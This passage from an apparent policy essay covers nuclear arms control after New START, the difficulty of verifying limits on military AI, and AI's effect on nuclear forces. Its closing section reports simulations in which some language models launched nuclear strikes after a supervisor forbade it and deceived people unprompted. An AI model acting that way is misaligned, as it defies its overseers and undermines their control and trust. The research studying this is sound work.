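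According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026), Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted broader talks that included China. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes the State Department's arms control chief, Thomas DiNanno, who called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". He pointed to China's build-up and to Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover.

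For a few days it looked as if an informal arrangement might replace the treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that an informal extension was hard to imagine, but that both sides saw a need for talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined dialogue under current conditions.

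Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the expiry. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations on limits. They also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev said this in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits them with helping to bring about the treaties of 1987 and 1991. The five recognised nuclear powers also said it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so the statement alone is a poor predictor of what follows.

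China's position resembles the Soviet one before 1972. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, including retired ones. A freeze would preserve that gap. According to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China wants the other two countries to make deep cuts first. At Shenzhen, Xi instead proposed regular high-level contacts and a way to communicate in a crisis.

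### Is the expiry a test?

If binding limits restrained the two largest arsenals, both should now grow faster than they would have under New START. They could grow quickly. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each and another 400 warheads for them in storage. It could double the number of warheads on these missiles without building anything new, although crews would need time to load them.

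There is little evidence yet of how the treaty's expiry has affected deployments, because the latest SIPRI estimates describe January 2026, a month before it lapsed. In June, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) said American and Russian deployments were likely to rise in the coming years. The expiry also ended the official data on which outside researchers relied, so the numbers will be harder to estimate.

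Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to New START's expiry. American advocates of more warheads justify them by China's build-up, which the treaty never limited. If Washington deploys more warheads, the expiry will have made this legal, but China may be the reason. The treaty had also been weakening since inspections stopped, so its expiry in February was not a sudden change. Production problems could also hide an effect. The new American land-based missile is at least four years late, and its Russian counterpart, Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed most of its tests.

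Comparing countries does not isolate the treaty's effect either. In the treaty's last full year, SIPRI's estimate for the United States stayed level, while its estimates for China, India and North Korea, which had no such treaty, all rose. But those three started with much smaller arsenals and might have expanded them under almost any rules. Russia may be a more useful case because China's build-up gives Russia less reason to add warheads than it gives the United States, though Russia would probably respond to an American increase.

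The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, although, as Perkovich notes, Russia was complying. No rush to build defences followed. Two decades later the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at one site, though in locations the treaty had not permitted. Russia responded mostly with other weapons. In 2018 Putin presented a hypersonic glider and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, both meant to evade defences, and blamed the American withdrawal for them. The Trump administration now plans a far larger shield called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

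The INF Treaty's end in August 2019 had a faster effect. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned. Russia has since fired its Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile, at Ukraine and deployed it in Belarus. But Russia had deployed a prohibited missile while the treaty was in force, and Washington also wanted such missiles to counter China. The hostility that ended the treaty could itself have led to many of these weapons.

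I think the INF case is still evidence that the rules had some effect. For nearly three decades neither side openly fielded a class of missile that both knew how to build, and both returned to it after the treaty ended. Kristensen and Korda list the lack of treaties among several causes of nuclear modernisation, but consider the desire for a secure second-strike force perhaps the most important.

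### How long the first limits took

The nuclear race ran for 18 years before the test ban, 27 before the first limit on launchers, and 46 before the first treaty to cut long-range forces. A 1959 treaty had already kept weapons out of Antarctica, but the two countries were not competing there. Over those 46 years, their arsenals grew from nine warheads to more than 60,000 and then began to shrink.

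The start of the race in military AI, if it is one, is harder to date. If it began with the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2017, a limit that took as long as the test ban would arrive in 2035, and one that took as long as the launcher freeze would arrive in 2044. If it began with the Harpy, more time has already passed than either nuclear limit took. By the nuclear standard, then, twelve years of talks in Geneva without a treaty is not unusually slow, and it is not good evidence that a treaty will never come.

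The order of the nuclear limits is probably a better guide for military AI than the number of years they took. The superpowers first restricted nuclear testing, which both publics disliked and each side could detect from a distance. They limited missile launchers only when neither side was far ahead and each could count the other's silos by satellite. A pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, like the test ban, would be a small sacrifice, but nobody could check it from orbit. A limit on autonomous drones would face from the start the problem that MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, created for launcher limits, because a government could keep the number of drones constant and improve their software.

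## Whether limits on military AI could be checked

An army can change a drone's software without any change visible to satellites. Inspectors would need close access to the weapon to check a limit on that software, and states rarely give their enemies such access. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control of any kind is what else inspectors might learn.

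### How much an inspector may learn

Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation for arms races, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, incomplete because a government can remove this fear by opening its bases and factories. If the other side would notice cheating at once, it doesn't need to trust anyone. But inspectors learn other things too. An inspector who searches an air base for banned missiles also sees where the base keeps its fuel and how well it guards its aircraft.

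A deal to limit military AI faces a *transparency–security trade-off*. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or out-arm the other side.

In their model, state B may arm and state A watches. In each period B can pay a cost k for an attempt to build a weapon, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, because B wants to bargain with its new strength. Let G be what B gains from having the weapon, compared with its position after being caught, and let S be the largest reward A could offer for compliance. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, B can be trusted to comply when

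[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. With invented values of k = 1, G = 50, S = 10 and λ = 0.1, the temptation is 4, and A must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If B could arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2), the temptation would rise to 9, and A would have to detect about 88% of them.

Suppose that any inspection good enough to detect more than 60% of B's attempts to arm would also give A the information it needs to win a war. If B arms slowly, the two sides can agree on a detection rate between 33% and 60%. No rate is acceptable to both if B arms quickly, even though a deal would save both money. A ban on a software function is probably closer to the case where B arms quickly, since an army that already has the drones can install the function overnight.

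Iraq shows how the trade-off looks to the inspected state. By 1996 it had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors asked to see his palaces because they were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security service that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

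Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted any inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings support the claim about inspections better than the claim about the war. Washington was trying to remove Saddam anyway, and a clean report from the inspectors might not have satisfied it.

### Which technologies can bear inspection

In 2023 Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe used two properties to examine which technologies make the trade-off worse. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship has guns and armour that merchant ships lack, while a quadcopter that drops grenades may be the same model that people use to film weddings. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely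 when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more about the technology's other uses when integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, by these two properties. Several changed category over time, so there are 29 cases in total.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements on both. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, which states checked through their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
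| Military use hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. One agreement, on biological weapons, with serious verification problems. |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the military and the economy, so inspecting them reveals little about tanks or fighter aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no concern about the country's wider defences. They also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

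An inspector who visited a drone factory to confirm that it made no armed drones would also see how many drones it could make in a war, which would help an enemy choose what to bomb. The inspector might also learn the design of the power systems in its commercial models, which would help a competitor. Cyber weapons are even harder to check, because a state that shows one to a rival also reveals the flaw it exploits, which the rival can then repair.

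Satellites were easy to inspect from afar in the 1960s but later became much harder to inspect. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not an anti-satellite weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

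Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into what they call the dead zone, along with drones and cyber weapons. Any difference between a military system and a civilian one would be in the code, and a government that showed its code might expose other weapons and commercial products. They think this would prevent limits on military AI even if rivals were equally strong and shared an interest in restraint. They suggest regulating how states use the technology instead of whether they possess it, but admit that others would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

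Vaynman and Volpe's forecast about AI goes beyond their evidence. Their 24 technologies are all weapons or the platforms that carry them, and they deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is what AI mostly does. Five cases are also a small sample. The exception among them, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, shows that states will sometimes sign a ban they cannot check, but also that such a ban is risky, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining. Some limits on military AI might also be checkable even if others are not, because what inspectors would need to see depends on the limit.

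### What an inspector could see under four limits

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be among the hardest to check. An inspector could measure a drone's size, range and warhead, and note whether it had a camera and a radio. Checking its algorithm would be harder, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey of past weapons limits by the Center for a New American Security. An inspector with access to the code could test whether it recognised people, but the army could install a different version after the inspector left. Devices that monitored the software continuously might detect the change. They could also cause a false alarm if an army updated its drones for an innocent reason just before a war and its enemy assumed it was breaking the ban.

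CNAS suggests a cruder rule that inspectors could apply by eye: prohibit all small armed drones, however they find their targets. Missile treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, so that inspectors did not have to establish which ones carried nuclear warheads. A drone ban would require states to give up far more. Ukraine could not give up its piloted drones, and a soldier can turn a commercial quadcopter into an armed drone by taping a grenade to it. States could instead require armies to keep sealed records of who approved each strike. Such records might settle a dispute about one attack, but the army under suspicion would keep them, and they would reveal a good deal to its enemy about how it fights.

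AI in nuclear launch decisions is even less visible, and CNAS doubts that an adversary could observe limits on it at all. Outsiders can read a government's published doctrine, but they cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the president's briefing. To find out, an inspector would have to examine the systems that warn of an attack and carry the order to retaliate, and would learn how to disable them. Civilian nuclear plants are easier to inspect because their narrow use leaves few secrets to expose. Launch systems also have a narrow use, but their few secrets are among the most dangerous a state has.

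A pledge on launch decisions may hold even if cheating can't be detected, provided that cheating brings almost no gain. In the invented example, the temptation to cheat disappears when the gain G falls from 50 to 10, so A does not need to detect anything. The exception is again a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, which would still have a reason to cheat and could do so unseen.

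Large training runs leave the most physical evidence, since satellites can find the data centres they need. A rule could also cover every run above a certain size, so inspectors would not have to decide which models were military. But the finished model is a file that an army can copy, adapt with far fewer chips than training required, and use in places inspectors do not visit. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a court found that even the developer could not see how its customer used the model.

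Limits on particular deployments are the easiest for inspectors to check. States could, for example, restrict how close uncrewed vessels may come to crewed ones, or keep armed drones out of a border zone. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel limited conventional forces by zone, and inspectors had to verify numbers only in certain areas. Zones would probably work better for large drones that need runways than for small ones, which are easier to smuggle. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia in lorries and launched them near air bases. A navy that had kept its uncrewed vessels at the agreed distance for years could also load different software onto them on the first day of a war.

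### Checking chips and data centres

Most technical work on verifying AI agreements concerns large training runs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines a system based on tracking chips, which are easier to track than algorithms or data. States would declare where their most advanced chips are, and inspectors would visit to confirm that nobody had moved or tampered with them. Each chip would keep a log of its activity that its owner could not alter without leaving traces, and inspectors would use the logs to check what the chips had done. One of the paper's sample rules would require developers to train large models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour.

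Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems in verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame. Rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections below or close to what states accept for nuclear safeguards. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads through a soft cover that hid their design. Chip inspectors would need a digital equivalent, which they do not yet have. Baker also recommends starting with a weak system that states can strengthen later, as they did with nuclear safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The study considered only treaties on computing-intensive AI development. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, which would presumably be among the companies inspected.

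Fujimoto and Benz identify a weakness in the comparison. Nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities that experts on both sides accept. Inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody can yet take a comparable measurement of a neural network that would convince everyone it will not do something harmful. A chip log might prove that a developer ran a required test, but experts could still disagree about what the result meant.

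Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper without formal peer review, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing was what its owner claimed, and that nobody is doing undeclared computing elsewhere. The paper proposes six layers of checks for uses of thousands of chips over several months:

- security features inside the chips
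- taps on the network cables between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use, to see whether the declared work accounts for it
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

The last three layers could begin soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. States will probably still be able to evade the three technical layers until researchers solve many problems. For example, inspectors cannot yet prove from network data that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared.

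Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, and their combined chance of catching a violation depends heavily on that independence. If each layer had a 30% chance, all six together would have about an 88% chance. But if a state built a secret data centre with chips that had no monitors, only the three layers that rely on people would still apply, and the chance would fall to about 66%.

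*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) fills in part of this scheme by describing a device for the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device would record a *hash* of everything that passed in or out, along with the time. A hash is a short code that anyone holding the original data can reproduce but nobody can turn back into the data. If an inspector later had doubts, the owner would have to show that the declared jobs matched the recorded traffic. The inspector would not have to read the traffic as it passed, which eases the trade-off between transparency and security. The design is still schematic, and it would need guards at the door, since an employee could carry results out on a disk.

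*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary physical inspections of data centres, chip factories and warehouses as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form, which would add short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant watch for deception, is not yet feasible.

Secret sites are harder to check than declared ones. A state could do forbidden research on a small hidden computing cluster and then use the results in a large declared training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review declared runs for unfamiliar methods, which might expose such research. These reviews would not help if the state also trained the model in secret.

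*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds that most are slight variants of the same approach. To find hidden sites, six of the eight would use satellites and five would protect whistleblowers. The proposals do not address whether their methods would still work as the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks. If a capability takes 16,000 chips today and better algorithms halve that number every year, it would take 1,000 chips after four years. Those would fit in a much smaller building, and many more states and companies could afford them. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the chip threshold and searching more places.

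*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also lists better algorithms and training spread over many sites among the core difficulties. It still concludes that states could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if they had the political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. Yet it says that the vast majority of the methods it reviews need years of research first. These two judgements are consistent only if early agreements rely on simple methods such as visits and informants.

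Like export controls on chips, these checks would miss small drones, so they would add little to the treaty under discussion in Geneva. They could help with a separate agreement on large military models, but military data centres would be the hardest to open to inspectors, because the computers that run a planning model may also hold the war plans.

### When a rule holds without inspectors

The protocol on blinding lasers is the best evidence that a rule can be useful even when nobody can check it. It has no inspectors, yet CNAS judges that it has worked remarkably well so far. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or briefly dazzle soldiers, and the protocol does not cover accidental blindness from these uses. An inspector would often struggle to tell banned lasers from permitted ones, because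 the harm a laser does depends partly on its power and the victim's distance.

CNAS gives two reasons for the success of the protocol on blinding lasers. First, armies gave up little, because the ban was narrow and still allowed dazzlers, which can temporarily disable an enemy with much less suffering. Second, violations would be hard to hide once a war began, because military doctors would start to see soldiers with burnt retinas. These injuries would provide a kind of verification, but only after the weapon had done its harm.

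The wider survey examines why some limits on weapons held and others failed, from ancient prohibitions on poison to the treaties of recent decades. Military value matters most. States seldom give up a weapon that does something no other weapon can, however horrible it is. Simple bans, such as the one on poison gas, have lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Limits on submarine attacks and on bombing cities, for example, broke down in wartime. A ban on a new weapon works better if it describes the weapon's purpose rather than its technical details. In 1899 states banned projectiles filled with gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead.

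Several agreements in the survey had no formal inspections, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using gas. According to CNAS, states complied mainly because they feared the enemy would reply in kind. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale but did not use it against armies that could retaliate with gas of their own. A government can respond to a violation only if it notices one, so these agreements still needed some verification, and states relied on what they could observe themselves.

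The survey also finds that an agreement's legal status has had little or no effect on its success. If so, a declaration might limit military AI as effectively as a treaty, and the lack of binding rules would be a weaker explanation for the spread of military AI. But the comparison has the same selection problem as studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments may use treaties for the limits they find hardest to keep and informal understandings for the easy ones. In that case, treaties could help a great deal and still fail as often as informal understandings.

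Judging by this record, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people looks less promising than the ban on blinding lasers did, because the weapons are more useful and violations would be harder to detect. Injuries treated in hospitals would expose the use of a blinding laser, but a soldier's wounds do not show whether the drone that killed him chose its own target or was steered by a pilot. If an army cannot tell whether its enemy has broken the ban, it cannot threaten to respond in kind.

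Even without foreign inspectors, such a ban could change behaviour inside the states that joined it. Their military lawyers would have to reject the banned weapons, their suppliers could refuse to build them, and an engineer who found a banned function in the code could cite the law. These restraints work best in countries where lawyers, companies and engineers can defy a ministry, so treaty sceptics would be right that an uncheckable rule restrains some armies more than others.

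## Whether military AI pushes nuclear-armed states to build and alert more weapons

Nuclear-armed states could react to military AI by building more weapons or by keeping existing ones ready to launch on shorter notice. A government might do either because it fears that AI will help an enemy find its hidden missiles, that software will misread a warning, or that AI-guided drones and cyberattacks will cut its leaders off from their weapons.

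Su and colleagues describe all three fears and write that emerging technologies such as AI drive nuclear modernisation "in large part". But much of their evidence is worries published by experts, and these lead to a build-up only if a government orders weapons because of them.

### How better tracking could lead to more missiles

A second-strike force survives mostly by hiding. Submarines patrol a large ocean, and heavy lorries carry missiles between garrisons, forests and tunnels. To destroy a lorry, an attacker has to photograph it, recognise it among thousands of other vehicles and hit it before it drives away. AI helps mostly with recognition. Software can search radar images much faster than analysts can, and it can match a vehicle in an image with a radio signal that another sensor picked up.

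Suppose a government wants ten launchers, on average, to survive a surprise attack. If it expects to lose a share p of its force, it needs

N = 10 / (1 − p).

| Share of launchers the government expects to lose | Launchers it needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 50 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 95% | 200 |

A government that has 50 launchers and expects to lose 80% of them in an attack would have ten left. If it raised its estimate of losses to 90%, it would need 100 launchers to keep the same ten. Its rival would see 50 new launchers and might want more warheads to aim at them.

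But even a real advance in tracking need not enlarge an arsenal, because the government has other options. It could keep its 50 launchers and plan to fire them before the attack landed, which is cheaper but makes a war by mistake more likely. Or it could spend the money on decoys, tunnels and quieter submarines, which reduce the expected losses without adding warheads.

### Whether hidden forces are becoming easier to find

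In *The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 article in *International Security*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate missiles and better sensors were making nuclear forces much more vulnerable than they had been in the Cold War. They used the example of North Korea, a small country with few roads where its launchers can hide. Russia and China are far larger, and both can shoot at the aircraft and satellites that look for their missiles.

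Wars with conventional missiles suggest how hard it is to destroy an enemy's launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and the US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Israel did much better in June 2025, when it claimed to have destroyed at least half of Iran's launchers in twelve days. But its aircraft were flying over Iran almost unopposed, and Iran was still firing on the last morning. If Iran's missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the surviving launchers could have fired enough of them to destroy Israel.

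Faster analysis also removes only part of an attacker's delay. If analysts need 20 minutes to identify a mobile launcher and a missile needs another 30 to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 33 kilometres, or about 3,500 square kilometres. Software that identified it in one minute would shrink that area to about 1,340 square kilometres. If a warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres, the attacker would then need roughly 27 warheads per launcher instead of 70. Against 100 launchers, that is still 2,700 warheads, more than the United States had deployed when New START expired.

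A heavy lorry can't go everywhere, so the actual search area would be smaller. The attacker would gain far more by tracking the launcher continuously and correcting the missile's aim in flight. That requires a network of satellites or drones that can see in any weather and survive long enough to keep watching. AI makes such a network more useful but doesn't replace it.

Missile submarines are even harder to find. Radio waves and light travel poorly through seawater, so navies hunting them rely mainly on sound, and a modern missile submarine may be nearly as quiet as the sea around it. AI could pick out faint patterns across hundreds of sensors, including some on uncrewed vessels. In 2020, Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s, even allowing for progress in hiding submarines. In 2019, Owen Coté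 of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had argued that American missile submarines remained very hard to find. Both could be right, since Coté was describing submarines at the time he wrote.

Navies and missile forces can also use AI to hide. Software can plan a patrol route around known sensors or predict when the next satellite will pass over a missile launcher. Small changes to an object's appearance can fool image-recognition software, so an attacker might waste a warhead on a painted decoy. Uncrewed search vessels have limited batteries, and they have to report what they find, which can reveal their location.

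No navy has publicly shown that it can use AI to follow a missile submarine throughout its patrol. This is only weak evidence that none can, because a navy with that ability would keep it secret.

### Fear without proof

This secrecy can lead governments to overestimate the technology. In the formula above, p is the government's own estimate, and a cautious planner who cannot rule out a breakthrough will set it high. A government that wrongly believed submarines had become easy to track could build as many new missiles as it would if the belief were true.

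Experts in several countries already write as if the danger were close. A 2018 paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited by Su and colleagues, described growing worry in China and Russia that the United States would learn to track mobile launchers. A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned in 2023 that AI might threaten second-strike forces and make a nuclear-armed enemy more likely to strike first in a crisis.

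A May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, comes closest to the predicted chain of events. The report raises the concern that AI and other new technologies will expose American submarines, and proposes mobile land-based missiles as a supplement. Chinese and Russian experts fear that AI will expose this kind of missile. If both fears are justified, the proposal would add one detectable weapon to another. The United States has no such missile on order.

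Pakistan has already developed missiles with several warheads, partly because India is improving its missile defences. Su and colleagues say those defences incorporate AI. Pakistan would probably have wanted to overwhelm them even without the AI, so the case is better evidence for missile defence leading to more warheads than for AI doing so.

### Warning systems and the false alarm of 1983

A state that plans to launch on warning needs that warning to be fast and accurate. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before incoming warheads explode, and outside experts say Russia does too. The US government believes China may be moving towards this posture. Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese missile officer, has said China could already retaliate before enemy warheads land. Some analysts think India is also preparing to launch on warning, because it now keeps Agni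 missiles in sealed canisters, which lets crews attach the warheads in advance. According to Su and colleagues, nobody has yet linked AI directly to any of these efforts.

The best-known failure of a warning system happened on 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He knew the system was new and doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently set off sensors meant to detect rocket flames.

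People can use Petrov's story to argue for or against putting AI in warning systems. Software can learn to recognise reflected sunlight because satellites often detect it. A program could also compare the satellite signal with radar data and report a mismatch. But Petrov also made a judgement about how Americans would start a war, and a program could not learn to make that judgement from real nuclear attacks because there is no data on them. Software might still reach his conclusion, but engineers would have no real cases on which to test it beforehand.

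Better software can reduce the number of false alarms, but those that remain can still be dangerous. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and the system gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. An alarm would then be real only about 0.1% of the time, and officers would be right to doubt it. In a severe crisis, the chance of attack might be 1% a day, and the same alarm would be real about 91% of the time. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that figure would rise to 99%. Most days would be safer, but a commander who received a false alarm in a crisis would have more reason to believe it.

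Petrov's alarm came during a tense month. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov distrusted his equipment despite the tension, but automation bias might lead an officer with much better equipment to believe a false alarm.

Designers who fear missing an attack more than raising a false alarm can set the software to report weaker signals. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike also gives states a reason to use more AI in their warning systems. An enemy could distort the results by corrupting the training data, and users might not notice because the software's reasoning is hard to inspect.

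The strongest argument that military AI is stabilising is that it could give leaders more time to decide. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. If officers need ten minutes to assess a warning and software reduces that to four, the president gains six minutes to think or to telephone the other side. However, the military might plan to use those minutes to prepare a larger strike. Kimball expects AI to reduce the time for judgement by speeding up the fighting that comes before a nuclear decision. He also worries that commanders will choose from a machine's list of options and overlook any that are not on it.

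Analysts disagree about how much AI nuclear commands already use. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into their nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that in the Pentagon the use of AI in nuclear command is "taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although AI already helps to protect nuclear command networks against cyberattack. Their account is more specific, so it seems the better guide to the United States. No comparable public account exists for Russia or China.

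AI might also enter nuclear command indirectly. The Pentagon is building a network that would connect sensors and commanders across all its forces and use AI to sort the incoming data. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the project's five lines of work is integrating the network with nuclear command and control. A president's briefing could then depend on software that the military bought for conventional war.

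Governments say little about military AI's effects on nuclear forces beyond the principle that people must decide on nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having endorsed that principle in some form. Israel and North Korea have not, and Russia's statements are vaguer than most. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy mentions the danger of "machine-speed escalation". Official Indian documents mostly avoid the subject, and it is retired officers who discuss it.

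### Drones and cyberattacks against nuclear command

An attacker can weaken a nuclear force without destroying its missiles, by blinding the radars and satellites that give warning or cutting the links that carry orders. AI may make such attacks cheaper. The tools Su and colleagues list include drone target recognition, anti-satellite weapons, and cyber operations that prevent a launch. States without nuclear weapons could also acquire some of these tools. Su and colleagues suggest that American allies such as Japan might do so if they lost confidence in American protection.

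The danger comes partly from equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. If the same satellite carries messages to tank brigades and to missile bases, an attack on it meant to stop the tanks may look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Breaking into a command network to read messages also takes much the same methods as breaking in to disable it, and the victim may not have time to tell which is happening.

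During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the centres that control Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the government had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The warning was short because the missile was fast and had little distance to travel. Su and colleagues, citing a Pakistani research centre, say the BrahMos missiles had AI-based guidance, but a BrahMos without AI would have been just as hard to assess. The experience could still give Pakistan a reason to automate part of its response.

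Ukraine has done more against a nuclear power's forces than anyone else. In 2024 and 2025, drones that Su and colleagues describe as AI-guided damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response. In November 2024, after some of these attacks, it widened the conditions under which it might use them to include aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear-armed backer. That change was aimed at Western support for Ukraine generally, and Moscow did not cite AI as a reason for it.

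Several other doctrines now threaten nuclear retaliation for attacks with non-nuclear weapons. North Korea's goes furthest, with a 2022 law that requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. North Korea has adopted a more dangerous posture in response to a threat to its command, but the law doesn't mention AI, and the country's main fear is probably that American and South Korean missiles would kill Kim Jong Un at the start of a war.

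The threat of attacks on nuclear command affects alert levels and launch procedures much more than the size of arsenals. Extra warheads don't help a government that can't order their use. It can instead build backup command posts, bury its cables, or give officers authority to fire if they lose contact with the capital, though this last option is risky.

### What language models do in simulated crises

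Researchers have also studied how language models behave when they play national leaders. The results have attracted a lot of attention because the models sometimes start simulated nuclear wars.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in a 14-turn game among eight imaginary nations. In each run, one model played all eight nations, and each nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Each model played each of three scenarios ten times. In the scenario that began without a war or attack, about 0.2% of the actions GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose were nuclear, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose no nuclear actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time.

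The models also increased their military strength in all three scenarios, even when nobody had attacked anyone. This result comes closest to supporting the claim that military AI pushes states to build more weapons. But Rivera and colleagues gave some of the simulated nations the goal of overturning the existing order, offered an action called "increase military capacities", and left out parliaments and most other limits on a real defence budget. They call their work a proof of concept.

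In *Nuclear Deployed!* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models. They made completing a task conflict with avoiding harm, to see whether an agent would take a catastrophic step. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some models deceived people without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes after a supervisor had forbidden it. Models with stronger reasoning were not reliably safer. This design can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

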